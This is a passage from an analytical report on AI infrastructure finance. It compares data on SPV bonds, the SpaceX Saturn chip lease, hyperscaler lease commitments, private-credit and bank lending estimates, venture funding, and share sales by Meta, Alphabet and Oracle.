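Labeling Hyperion's debt as bonds or as private credit substantially changes the published totals. If the totals don't already include Hyperion, adding it would raise Mondaq's count of 2025 hyperscaler bonds, $121 billion, by 22 percent, and the estimate by Aldasoro and colleagues of new private credit to AI firms, just over $40 billion, by about two thirds. Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast classed private placements of investment-grade debt as private credit, a definition that covers the bank's own Hyperion deal. Combining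 a bond total from one source with a private-credit total from another may count Hyperion twice or omit it. The cleanest solution is to give SPV debt its own row, labeled by what secures it.

### SpaceX's Saturn Funding Trust

The vehicle that SpaceX used in autumn 2026 borrowed against chips instead of buildings. SpaceX first disclosed the deal on 26 October as an equipment lease of about $40 billion with Apollo. NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Agrees To $40 Billion Chip-Financing Deal With Apollo* reports that the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default had just reached a record, at a level more typical of a junk-rated company. By 20 November, investors had ordered enough for Apollo and Goldman Sachs to increase the package to about $44 billion, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*.

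Saturn Funding Trust sells the debt and passes the money to another company, which buys Nvidia's Rubin chips and leases them to SpaceX. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* takes this description from CNBC. According to other reports, the trust buys the chips itself, but the money reaches Nvidia either way. *SpaceX Anleihe*, from the German investment site AktienCheck, gives the sizes and interest rates of the three known classes of bonds.

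| Part of the package | Billions of dollars | Interest rate | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A-2 | 4.4 | 7.666% | A3 |
| Class A-3 | 25.2 | 8.259% | A3 |
| Class B | 2.6 | 8.759% | Baa1 (preliminary) |
| Secured loan and any other notes | about 12 (what remains of 44) | not published | not published |

The chips should cost about $47.3 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *SpaceX發債320億美元買輝達晶片 銀行先設防*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. The $40.2 billion the trust first planned to raise would have covered 85 percent of that, and the larger $44 billion package would cover 93 percent. The order may have grown along with the package, so the debt share is probably between 85 and 93 percent.

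Under SpaceX's lease, lenders' repayment does not depend on what the chips are worth later. Each rent payment equals 5 percent of the financed cost, plus interest on what is still owed. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* reports that SpaceX pays every quarter for five years, so the twenty payments repay the whole cost. SpaceX must pay "come hell or high water", even if the chips break or a disaster destroys them, and it also pays all the running costs. At Hyperion, by contrast, the debt runs for sixteen years after the first lease ends, which is why Meta had to guarantee the buildings' value.

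Moody's rated the largest class A3, one notch above SpaceX's own rating, and KBRA, a smaller agency, rated it A-. Both cited the lease terms as one reason, according to El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*, a Spanish version of a *Financial Times* article. Investors still demanded about 8.3 percent when SpaceX's ordinary bonds due in 2031 yielded about 7.2 percent, so borrowing cost more on the better-rated debt. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights attributes this to buyers' losses on SpaceX's earlier bonds. Lenders also find chips hard to value, and Moody's stresses that the bonds depend on a single company's ability to pay.

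The lenders still cared about the collateral. Musk wants to put data centres in orbit, and people close to the deal told the *Financial Times* that lenders had tried to bar him from launching the chips because nobody could repossess them in orbit. It is unclear whether the final documents contain the ban. SpaceX plans to use the chips on the ground, and Moody's report also places them in American data centres that SpaceX controls.

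SpaceX's accounts should show most of the Saturn obligation once the leases begin, in the first half of 2027, although several reports credit Saturn with keeping the borrowing off the company's balance sheet. Tom's Hardware describes the contract as a finance lease. A KBRA representative told CNBC that the debt itself should stay off the balance sheet but that SpaceX will have to record the related liabilities when the leases start. Meta's accounts will show much less of Hyperion, because Meta can treat each four-year lease as a separate decision.

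Saturn's investors resemble Hyperion's. Buyers had committed to more than $19 billion of the bonds before the sale, including $4 billion from PIMCO, and BlackRock, KKR and Goldman's own asset managers made early commitments. An investment manager quoted by El Cronista expected insurers to be interested. Sources again label the deal differently. SpaceX calls it a lease, NDTV Profit's syndicated report calls the debt private bonds, and *SpaceX Anleihe* calls it a securitization. *SpaceX Anleihe* also cites $232 billion of investment-grade bonds from large AI companies since January, a count that excludes structured deals such as Saturn, the largest chip financing on record.

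### Lease commitments across the hyperscalers

Public documents this detailed are rare. MTS counts about a dozen American campuses of 1 GW or more under construction and finds that only Hyperion has both a full published credit opinion and a completed sale of notes. Analysts who want a total therefore use the lease commitments in the hyperscalers' filings.

| Who counted | Billions of dollars | Date | What the figure covers |
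|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 969 | End of 2025 | All future lease payments of the five hyperscalers |
| Moody's | 662 | End of 2025 | Only leases that had not begun |
| PIMCO | 675 | End of February 2026 | Lease payments not yet on balance sheets |
| PIMCO | 822 | Later in 2026 | Lease payments not yet on balance sheets |
| Oracle | 248 | Late 2025 | Oracle's additional lease commitments |

Shaping Tomorrow relays two Moody's figures that differ by $307 billion because one includes leases that have begun, which are already on the balance sheet. Moody's $662 billion and PIMCO's $675 billion appear to measure the same thing two months apart. PIMCO's figure rose 22 percent, to $822 billion, after about one more round of quarterly filings. The totals therefore differ mainly because they are from different dates and because some include leases that have begun.

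Oracle's $248 billion in lease commitments, which World Finance takes from a quarterly filing, equals more than a third of Moody's $662 billion for the five companies. Of the five, Oracle covers the smallest share of its capex with its own cash. Its leases run for 15 to 19 years, while most of its customers' contracts end within five, so it may have to keep paying rent on data centres long after those customers leave. Moody's $662 billion equals 113 percent of the five companies' debt as adjusted by Moody's, which implies about $586 billion of adjusted debt.

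The hyperscalers' $822 billion of leases is undiscounted rent due over many years, while their $801 billion of capex for 2026 is one year's purchases, so adding the two would overstate their annual spending. If the companies paid the $822 billion evenly over 15 years, it would come to about $55 billion a year, or 7 percent of 2026 capex. Discounted at 6 percent, those payments would be worth about $530 billion today, or less if they started later.

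Rent also covers more than the cost of the building. In April 2026 KBRA gave a preliminary rating to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan campus that Oracle will lease and guarantee. KBRA expects the rent to average 1.13 times the interest and principal due on the notes. If the notes charged 7 percent and the owner repaid them in equal instalments over 15 years (both numbers are invented), the rent would total about $26 billion. The campus would then appear as $14 billion in a count of bonds and $26 billion in a count of leases, and adding the two would give $40 billion of AI funding for construction that cost perhaps $14 billion plus the owner's equity.

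Lease totals also leave out some obligations. Moody's lists Meta's $28 billion guarantee separately, and the rent for Hyperion's later four-year periods may not count as a commitment while Meta can still leave. Adding up the debts of SPVs gives a narrower measure. High Yield Harry puts the AI debt that Oracle, Meta, xAI and CoreWeave have moved into SPVs at $120 billion, less than a fifth of Moody's total for leases that had not begun. Much of the rest must be rent owed to ordinary landlords, who borrow in their own names or build with their own money.

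### Cash for the chips, debt for the buildings

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks hyperscalers buy equipment with their own money and rely on outside lenders to finance buildings and power, where debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost. That would explain how the companies can appear to have little debt while the data centres they use carry a lot of it.

The campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes costs $8.2 billion, of which $2.6 billion is for buildings and power. If debt funds 70 to 80 percent of the buildings and power, and the companies buy all the equipment with their own cash, debt funds $1.8–2.1 billion, or 22 to 25 percent of the campus. But Van Nieuwerburgh also cites Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast, in which debt funds about 40 percent of all data-centre spending. For this campus, that would be $3.3 billion, more than the total cost of the buildings and power. Either some of the debt pays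 for equipment, or the two sources cover different mixes of assets.

Morgan Stanley's forecast includes ordinary data centres, where buildings make up more of the cost, and it allots $1.3 trillion to buildings. The forecast's private credit and securitization total $950 billion, or 73 percent of the building cost, which is within Van Nieuwerburgh's range. This match is weak support because the bank calculated the $800 billion of private credit by assuming a 70 percent ratio. The remaining $200 billion of debt is corporate bonds, which can also pay for chips.

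Debt secured on the chips themselves was small when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote. In 2025 the investment firm Valor Equity Partners set out to borrow from private-credit funds, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to Musk's AI company xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk Allies to Raise Up to $12 Billion for xAI Chips*. By October the plan had grown to $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, according to TechRepublic's *Musk's xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (2025). Nearly $2 billion of the equity was from Nvidia, which was also selling the chips. CoreWeave followed in March 2026 with an $8.5 billion loan secured on chips and a customer contract, and in December it was working on another of $4.3 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh conceded in his September draft that the leasing model "is beginning to extend" to chips. Saturn, priced two months later, was more than three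 times the size of any of these chip financings.

The xAI vehicle, CoreWeave's March loan and Saturn total about $65 billion over fourteen months. That is about an eighth of the five hyperscalers' forecast equipment spending for 2026, which is about $530 billion on the rough assumption that equipment makes up two thirds of their capex. None of the borrowers is among the five. Smaller private deals would raise the total, but probably not enough to refute the claim that the largest companies buy most of their chips without pledging them to lenders.

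Two other developments weaken the argument more. CoreWeave's March loan is backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Meta is therefore using chips that CoreWeave bought with borrowed money and that never enter Meta's capex. The hyperscalers' operating cash also no longer covers everything they buy. Amazon sold $48 billion of bonds in a quarter when its operating cash covered 56 percent of its capex, so the bonds are paying for servers as much as for anything else.

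For hyperscalers, Van Nieuwerburgh's split still describes which assets lenders can seize, because these companies' bonds are seldom secured on particular chips, but it is now a poor guide to where the money for chips comes from. For SpaceX and the neoclouds it gets both wrong, since their lenders hold the chips as collateral and, in Saturn's case, provided around nine tenths of the price.

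## Loan databases and supervisors' surveys of lenders

Nobody has to announce private loans, so counts of bond sales and published deal documents miss many of them. Data firms gather some lenders' records and sell access to them, and supervisors collect others from the banks they oversee. These records are the best evidence on who would lose money if AI companies failed to repay, but they seldom show what a borrower bought.

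### Private credit loans to AI companies

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS report that private credit funds had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to firms that PitchBook classifies under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, almost 8 percent of all the loans the funds held. The funds lent these firms over $40 billion in 2025, up from about $3 billion in 2010.

| Private credit loans | To AI firms | To other firms |
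|---|---|---|
| Average size | $169 million | $90 million |
| Interest above the benchmark rate | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Average length | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Share secured on collateral | 46% | 48% |

AI firms accounted for about 4 percent of new loans in 2025 but 8 percent of outstanding loans, though a growing sector should have a larger share of new lending than of old. The 4 percent is probably a share of the number of loans, and the 8 percent a share of their dollar value. AI firms' loans are nearly twice as large as other firms', so 4 percent of new loans would be about 7 percent of the money lent.

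A second check is less reassuring, because the BIS figures seem to describe a steadier business that began before the data-centre boom. If loans last 4.7 years and funds lend $40 billion a year, about $190 billion would be outstanding at any time. The total is above $200 billion, which suggests that funds lent about as much to these firms in each of the preceding years as in 2025, unless PitchBook still lists some repaid loans. By contrast, UBS counted an eightfold rise in AI data-centre and project financing between 2024 and 2025.

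Much of that business is probably software. An average loan of $169 million would pay for about 2 percent of Van Nieuwerburgh's standard campus. According to the *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, private-equity firms back most of the companies that borrow this way, and private credit often finances their buyouts. If a private-equity firm borrows $169 million to help buy a cloud-software company, PitchBook may record a loan to an AI firm even if none of the money goes to servers.

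Lenders charge AI firms about the same interest as other borrowers, even after Aldasoro and colleagues adjust for the size and length of the loan and the age and location of the borrower. Lenders therefore seem to regard AI firms as average risks, while the share prices of AI companies imply exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits. But the interest rates and share prices could both be right. A lender receives no more than the agreed interest however well the company does, so a firm with an ordinary chance of default and a small chance of enormous success could deserve an ordinary interest rate and a high share price. The share prices are also mostly those of giant companies, while the loans mostly went to much smaller ones.

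The FSB's report also cites an OECD figure that AI-related sectors accounted for 34 percent of private credit deals in 2025, up from an average of 17 percent over the previous five years. This is very different from the BIS findings, and the FSB does not reconcile them. The OECD may count more industries as AI-related, or it may include the large asset-backed deals that the BIS leaves out. Neither percentage can safely be applied to the whole private credit market until someone publishes both lists of borrowers for comparison.

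### The BIS projection and Morgan Stanley's forecast

Aldasoro and colleagues project that outstanding private credit to AI firms could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. They assume it will grow in line with AI investment, which they expect to rise by 50 to 300 percent. Growth of 50 percent would turn $200 billion into $300 billion, but growth of 300 percent would turn it into $800 billion, so for the upper figure they may have meant that investment would triple.

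They assume that private credit keeps a constant share of AI investment, although they argue elsewhere in the paper that its role is growing quickly. The projection is also out of date, because hyperscalers' capex was on course to rise by 93 percent in 2026 alone, well above the 50 percent assumed for five years in the lower figure.

Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast of $800 billion of private credit is 70 percent of a remainder. It is larger and falls two years earlier than the other figure, but the two measure different things.

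| | BIS | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| What it adds up | Loans outstanding in 2030 | New funding from 2025 through 2028 |
| Borrowers | Companies in AI, big data and cloud technology | Anyone building or equipping a data centre |
| Kinds of lending | Direct loans by private credit funds | Direct loans, asset-based finance, construction and infrastructure loans, privately placed bonds |
| Amount | $300–600 billion | $800 billion |
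| Implied lending a year | $64–128 billion | $200 billion |

The last row divides the BIS's stock of loans by their average length of 4.7 years to get a yearly flow. This widens the gap between the two estimates, so the difference between a stock and a flow doesn't explain it. The top of the BIS range is three quarters of Morgan Stanley's total but less than two thirds of its yearly rate, because Morgan Stanley expects its $800 billion within four years.

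Definitions explain more of the difference between estimates. In its April 2026 review of financial stability, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reprints Morgan Stanley's forecast and notes that the private credit figure includes asset-backed financing.

Goldman Sachs counted nearly $200 billion of private-market data-centre deals between the start of 2025 and July 2026, or about $125 billion a year. That is about $85 billion a year more than the BIS's figure, which covers only direct loans. This suggests that the difference in definition explains roughly half of the $160 billion gap between the BIS's 2025 figure and Morgan Stanley's yearly average. The other half may be lending that Morgan Stanley expected later in the four years, or lending that won't happen. The definition could well explain more than half, because any software loans in the BIS figure would have to be removed for the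 two counts to cover the same borrowers.

The FSB also reprints Morgan Stanley's split, in a chart credited to both Morgan Stanley and the Bank of England. Its reappearance in official reports adds no independent support. The IMF cautions that the estimates date from July 2025 and that spending and funding may turn out meaningfully higher. The FSB puts the whole private credit market at $1.5–2 trillion, using the narrow definition, which covers direct loans to medium-sized companies. Dividing $800 billion by that total would wrongly suggest that data centres are about to absorb around half of the market, because much of the $800 billion falls outside that definition.

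### Bank lending to private credit funds

Private credit funds borrow from banks so that they can lend more than their investors have paid in. A bank can therefore be exposed to a data centre without having lent to its owner. The FSB asked national authorities how much their banks had committed to these funds. The total for 2024 was about $220 billion, including money not yet drawn, or less than 0.5 percent of the banks' total assets.

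The United States, the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong supplied the figures, but their methods differed. The euro area's figure covers only twelve banks and only the money that funds had already drawn. British officials collected data specially and classified the loans by hand, and the FSB thinks the result is probably too low. Hong Kong scaled up its figure from a sample of banks. The $220 billion is therefore best read as only the lending that supervisors could identify.

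Estimates from commercial data run from $270 billion to $500 billion. The lower figure comes from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which estimated bank lending worldwide at $268 billion at the end of 2023. This is higher than the FSB's count from a year later, so market growth cannot explain the difference. The higher estimates come from private analysts who studied American banks' public filings using a slightly broader definition. They found that the largest banks had lent about $300 billion and promised another $155 billion, and that American branches of European banks had lent $91 billion. These amounts total $546 billion, which is above the FSB's own range, perhaps because the analysts' categories overlap. In its press release, the FSB (2026) cites the width of the range as evidence that the data are poor.

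None of these figures separates out AI. If banks' credit lines supported AI loans in proportion to the BIS's 8 percent, the amount would be $18–40 billion. The OECD's 34 percent, applied generously to both old and new loans, would give $75–170 billion. The highest result is almost ten times the lowest, and neither percentage came from data on the funds that the banks lend to.

### Why supervisors cannot see the total

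Supervisors have no agreed definition of private credit, and the FSB describes at least four in use. Banks' regulatory reports often have no line for it, and a bank's loan to a fund manager can be hard to label because the manager may run a lending business and a private-equity business together. Hyperion's bonds would fall outside the FSB's own narrow definition but inside a wider one that includes privately placed investment-grade debt arranged by an asset manager.

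The FSB reports that some banks struggle to total their exposures across business lines, particularly when a fund discloses little about its loans. Supervisors' stress tests of those banks have the same gaps.

American supervisors have some of the best data. The Federal Reserve requires the large banks in its stress tests to report details of every commercial loan facility above $1 million. These banks hold more than 85 percent of American banking assets. Researchers used the reports to study business development companies, a type of fund that lends to smaller firms, and found that five banks had provided 63 percent of the money committed to these funds and ten banks 84 percent. But the reports cover only loans that banks hold, so if a bank lends to a fund and the fund lends to a data-centre developer, they show the first loan but not the second.

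Loans that cross borders are harder for supervisors to trace. About 70 percent of one common type of lending by euro-area banks to private credit funds goes to borrowers outside the European Union, most of them based in the United States or exposed to it. A European supervisor can ask the bank about the loan but may have no power to ask the American fund what it did with the money. The IMF finds a similar pattern across all non-bank financial firms, a much wider group that includes insurers and hedge funds. Banks' exposure to these firms has grown to nearly 13 percent of world GDP, and nearly half of it is cross-border.

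Data firms such as PitchBook fill some of the gaps, but they choose their own categories and charge for access. According to American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system*, the information regulators need is fragmented or behind paywalls. Credit ratings help less than they do for public bonds, because ratings on private loans are usually private.

First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, which sold and financed used cars, went bankrupt in late 2025. Neither was connected to AI, but their failures showed how much lenders can miss about their borrowers. According to the FSB, some of the companies that failed at that time had borrowed off their balance sheets, and individual lenders could not tell how much these companies owed in total. In some cases banks had lent to the failed company, to private credit funds that had also lent to it, and to other investors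 with a stake in it. Several of these connections became fully apparent only after the default. The markets absorbed the losses without much strain. The AI boom also relies on off-balance-sheet vehicles and overlapping lenders, though the best-known vehicles have a much stronger company paying the rent.

### Data centres as commercial property

The IMF's April review classes data centres as commercial property, alongside offices and shops, and calls them the sector's best-performing part. A box in the review reports $46 billion in sales of data-centre ABS and CMBS since 2018, about 70 percent of it ABS. Amazon raised slightly more than that total from bonds in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The IMF describes securitization as a niche source of money and expects it to reach $150 billion by 2028, the same as Morgan Stanley's forecast.

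The $46 billion figure, which appears to come from Bank of America, is lower than the $50 billion or more that Morgan Stanley had already counted by July 2025, even though both kinds of bond set sales records that year. The two banks must include different deals. The difference barely affects the split of AI funding because both totals are small.

Commercial banks have a larger part than the securitization figures suggest. The IMF expects them to remain a crucial bridge between short construction loans and permanent financing. If investors refused to buy the bonds that usually repay a construction loan, the bank would be left with a loan it had planned to hold only briefly. The IMF says this could happen because projects depend on a few large tenants, equipment ages quickly, developers start some buildings without a tenant, and power grid connections now take two to seven years.

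The property view suits lenders whose claim is on a building or its rent, but a supervisor who tracked only property loans would miss chip financings such as Saturn.

### Who would bear the losses

Losses on a private loan reach several parties in a fixed order, and the loan terms show roughly where each party's loss begins. In the following example, the lending limits are real and the other numbers are invented. The owner of a building worth $100 borrows $75 from a private credit fund, within the 70 to 80 percent of value that lenders often advance. The fund then borrows from a bank against that loan. The FSB reports that banks lend up to 65 percent of the value of such assets, so the bank would lend the fund up to about $49.

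Suppose the tenant leaves and the building sells for $60. The owner loses its $25. The fund recovers $60 of its $75, so its investors lose $15, and the bank gets its $49 back. The bank would lose money only if the building sold for less than half its original value. In practice, the bank would usually have a claim on many of the fund's loans, which protects it further unless the loans fail together, as they could if they all depended on the same few tenants.

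Many bank loans to funds are safer still. The most common kind is a subscription line, a short loan that lets a fund start lending before it collects the money its investors have promised. The investors' promise secures the loan, so the bank gets repaid even if the fund's data-centre loans go bad, provided that the investors pay what they owe.

Most of the losses on private credit would therefore fall on the funds' investors, mainly pension funds and insurers. The FSB cites a rough estimate that 10 percent of North American life insurers' portfolios may be private credit, compared with 3 percent for other insurers. Individuals hold about 13 percent of the US market, up from almost nothing a decade ago. Some of the funds they invest in allow withdrawals every quarter, usually limited to 5 percent of the fund's value. In early 2026 several funds received requests above the limit and paid out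 only up to it.

Banks have other links to the same borrowers that weaken this protection. About half of the companies that borrow from private credit funds also have a relationship with a bank, usually a credit line they can draw on when short of cash. Banks also pay private credit funds to take on the risk of some bank loans, in deals called synthetic risk transfers. If another bank has lent to the fund, part of the risk returns to the banking system.

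For lenders to hyperscalers, the main danger is that equipment loses its value too early. The IMF estimated from the accounts of ten hyperscalers, three of them Chinese, that their buildings and equipment last about seven years on average. It calculated that if these lasted only three years and the companies borrowed to replace them, the companies' debt would rise from about $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The yearly cost of insuring that debt against default, now between 0.2% and 1.6%, would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. This is a severe case because it assumes that the companies would pay for every replacement with debt, and they would probably cut other spending first. The IMF considers the danger mainly a business risk, and it found stronger finances at hyperscalers and chip makers than at data-centre operators and power companies.

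Private credit funds also lend to businesses that AI may damage. Software companies account for about a fifth of direct lending, according to the IMF, and software loans may exceed half of net asset value at funds that borrow heavily. PitchBook's big data and cloud categories probably include some of these companies, so part of the BIS's $200 billion may be at risk if AI succeeds.

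## Records of share sales, sovereign investment and state support

Equity and government support are less well documented than loans, which both the borrower and the lender usually record. Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast grouped private equity, venture capital, governments and banks in a $350 billion remainder. It had no row for new share sales by listed companies, although hyperscalers have since raised large sums that way.

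### Venture totals

Venture capital is money that investors pay for shares in private companies, most of them young. Data firms collect deals from announcements, filings and investors, and each firm has its own rules about which deals to count. Four counts cover January to September 2026. Newmoney's *KPMG* (2026) gives the accounting firm KPMG's total, and Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives one from the data firm CB Insights. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) gives the total from Crunchbase, another data firm. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) gives a narrower count by the investment firm DataTribe, based on PitchBook data.

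| Who counted | January–September 2026, billions of dollars | Third quarter alone | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 728.3 | 170.9 | Worldwide |
| CB Insights | 698.3 | 187.2 | Worldwide |
| Crunchbase | 679 | 159 | Worldwide |
| DataTribe, from PitchBook | 187.25 | not given | United States, seed to Series E |

The three worldwide totals are within about 7 percent of one another. KPMG's is the highest for the nine months, but CB Insights' is the highest for the third quarter. Subtracting the third quarter from the nine months gives a first-half total of $557 billion for KPMG and $511 billion for CB Insights. The firms probably use different definitions and assign some large rounds to different dates.

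DataTribe's figure is about a quarter of the others because it leaves out other countries and every round after Series E. Companies letter their funding rounds in order, and Anthropic completed its Series E in 2025, so DataTribe's figure excludes everything Anthropic raised in 2026.

CB Insights puts AI companies' share of its venture total at $495.5 billion, or 71 percent. The OECD's estimate is 61 to 66 percent, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Neither share measures funding for computers. CB Insights' venture total includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club, and its AI total includes companies such as Databricks, which sells data software and raised $5 billion in the third quarter. Among the largest deals Kommersant lists for that quarter, the companies that build data centres or rent out chips were Crusoe, Nscale and Fluidstack. Together they raised $7.8 billion, less than 8 percent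 of the quarter's AI total. Smaller companies of this kind would add to that. Developers also spend venture money on renting computers, but records of share sales don't show how much.

Venture totals also include money that investors have promised but may not have paid. In 2025, SoftBank announced an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and the rest by the end of the year. SoftBank could reduce the later payment if OpenAI failed to reorganise its corporate structure in time. A database that recorded $40 billion in April would have overstated the money paid by $30 billion, and its total would have stayed too high if SoftBank had reduced the later payment.

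Cloud companies sometimes pay for shares with credits for their own computing services. Press reports in 2023 described much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI this way. Counting these credits as compute funding is reasonable, but they aren't cash from an outside investor. Microsoft had already paid for the machines through its capex, so adding the credits to that capex counts the same servers twice.

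A company can spend the money from a share sale on anything it needs, including salaries, offices and acquisitions as well as compute. Sometimes the company receives none of it, because an employee or an early investor is selling existing shares.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic raised

CB Insights counted $132 billion in venture funding for OpenAI and $95 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. The two companies received a third of all venture funding and 46 percent of the venture funding for AI. OpenAI raised $122 billion of its total in the first half and $10 billion in the third quarter. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo raised $180 billion in the first quarter. Any estimate of equity funding for AI in 2026 therefore depends mostly on how it treats a few deals.

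Anthropic's share prospectus shows that it still holds most of the money it has ever raised, so investors have paid in most of what they promised. Little of that money has reached the suppliers of computers. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was less than a tenth of the $95 billion it raised over nine months, and customer revenue covered part of that bill.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. When Amazon announced its $50 billion investment in February 2026, it said it would pay $15 billion first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. If Amazon had not yet made the second payment, OpenAI would have received at most $97 billion of the $132 billion. CB Insights' figure is therefore an upper limit on the cash OpenAI has received.

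Anthropic has not yet raised the money from its planned sale of shares to the public, so it belongs in none of these totals. When the sale happens, the proceeds will probably be counted in stock-market statistics rather than venture capital statistics. A split that tracked only venture capital would then show frontier developers' equity funding falling when it had actually risen.

### Listed companies that sell shares

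Meta's plan to raise $95 billion by selling shares was the largest of 2026. Meta's announcement (2026) confirms the total but shows that most of it was not yet on offer. The plan consisted of $22.5 billion of common stock, $12.5 billion of preferred shares and an at-the-market programme of about $60 billion, in which a company sells new shares gradually at the market price. Later the same day, Meta increased the common stock to $25 billion, which brought the plan to $97.5 billion.

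The three parts will bring in cash at very different times. The preferred shares were due to raise about $12.5 billion on 29 October, according to Meta's pricing announcement. They pay 6.5 percent a year until August 2029 and then convert into ordinary shares. An investor who paid $1,000 will receive between 1.362 and 1.6 ordinary shares, depending on Meta's share price. If the price is between $625 and about $734, those shares will be worth $1,000. Below $625, the investor bears the loss. The preferred shares count as equity because Meta never has to repay the $1,000 in cash, although until 2029 they cost Meta about $810 million a year, similar to interest on a bond.

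The common stock involves a forward sale, which works as follows:

1. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs borrow 40 million existing Meta shares and sell them to investors at $625 each. Meta receives nothing.
2. On a date that Meta chooses, no later than 19 November 2027, it issues 40 million new shares to the banks.
3. The banks pay Meta about $622.92 a share, or $24.9 billion in all, subject to adjustments, and can return the shares they borrowed.

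Meta has set the price now for shares whose proceeds it may not need until 2027. A count of share sales would include the $25 billion in 2026, but Meta's cash-flow statement will show it in whichever year Meta settles the agreement.

Meta intends to carry out the $60 billion programme but says that it has signed no agreement and may not go ahead. The programme depends on a new class of non-voting shares, which should start trading in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Of the $97.5 billion, 13 percent was due in 2026, about a quarter is under contract for delivery by late 2027, and the rest may never be raised.

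Alphabet raised money by selling shares in June. CNA's *Alphabet to raise $84.75 billion in upsized equity offering* divides the total into $18 billion of ordinary shares, $16.75 billion of convertible preferred shares, $10 billion of shares sold directly to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and $40 billion of shares to be sold at the market price from the third quarter. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 3 June that the company had raised about $45 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Raises $45 Billion In Oversubscribed Equity Offering To Fund AI Push* (2026).

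Alphabet plans to use about $30 billion of the other $40 billion to cover taxes on employees' share awards, according to ABC Money's *Alphabet Capital Raise Upsized to $84.75bn* (2026). When an employee's shares become available, Alphabet keeps some back, pays the employee's tax bill in cash, and sells new shares to replace that cash. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Announcement): $80bn capital raise* also assigns only the first $40 billion of the original plan to AI infrastructure. At most, therefore, about $55 billion of the $84.75 billion could pay for AI.

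Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter, when the market-price programme began, and may have spent all of it on tax bills. The earlier calculation that Alphabet's own cash covered as little as 19 percent of its capex that quarter assumed that all of this money went to capex, so the true percentage is probably higher.

Oracle sold shares because it was running out of room to borrow. *Oracle shares rise as US$50 billion fundraising eases data centre funding fears* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that in February the company planned to raise $45–50 billion during 2026, up to $20 billion of it by selling shares at the market price, and said the mix would help it keep its investment-grade rating. It had sold the full $20 billion by the end of August. In November it raised another $9.9 billion from shares and $10 billion from bonds paying 7 to 8.65 percent (Oracle,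 2026).

| Billions of dollars | Share sales announced in 2026 | Cash received or due in 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 84.75 | about 57 | about 28, at the market price |
| Meta | 97.5 | 12.5 | 24.9 by November 2027; about 60 planned |
| Oracle | 30 | about 30 | none announced |
| Total | about 212 | about 99 | about 113 |

The table leaves out preferred shares that Oracle sold in February and whatever SpaceX raised when it went public in June. The $99 billion equals 12 percent of the five hyperscalers' forecast capex for 2026, or 11 percent without the $12.4 billion that Alphabet may have spent on taxes. None of the three companies promised to spend the proceeds on data centres. Oracle lists capex among the possible uses, alongside debt repayment, acquisitions, dividends and buybacks.

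Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast treats all capex not paid for with bonds as paid from operating cash, so it would count the proceeds of a share sale as operating cash. Bahure's 60 percent estimate for internal cash has the same flaw. Subtracting $87 billion, the total without Alphabet's third-quarter sales, from his $471 billion would leave $384 billion, or 49 percent of his total. The correction is large enough to matter, but it is rough because some of the money arrived late in the year and his capex figure dates from May.

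Selling shares may also become harder. Oracle sold its November shares at $116, 11.2 percent below the previous Friday's close, according to Reuters' *Oracle raises $20 billion through stock and bond sales*. ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026) reports that the price fell to $101.17 within days. Oracle says it now has all the money it needs to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, and it has promised not to raise more for AI before the end of its 2030 financial year. That claim depends on its forecast that free cash flow will turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year. Oracle also has to pay rent on $248 billion of lease commitments, which its landlords have to finance in the meantime.

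### Suppliers that fund their customers

Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion in Meta's offering, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom together expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the shares. Reuters describes the deal as adding to concerns about circular financing, because all three companies sell chips to the AI industry. Even the full $5 billion is less than 4 percent of the $135–145 billion Meta expects to spend on capex this year, and Meta could easily buy chips without it.

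Supplier funding can inflate both total recorded spending on compute and the share of it attributed to equity, and the effect is larger when the customer has few other sources of money. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back as revenue, so it has in effect exchanged $3 billion of goods for $10 billion of shares. A tally would show $10 billion of equity and $10 billion of spending on compute. If the developer could have raised only $5 billion from other investors instead, recorded spending would have been half as large, or the chips would have had to be cheaper.

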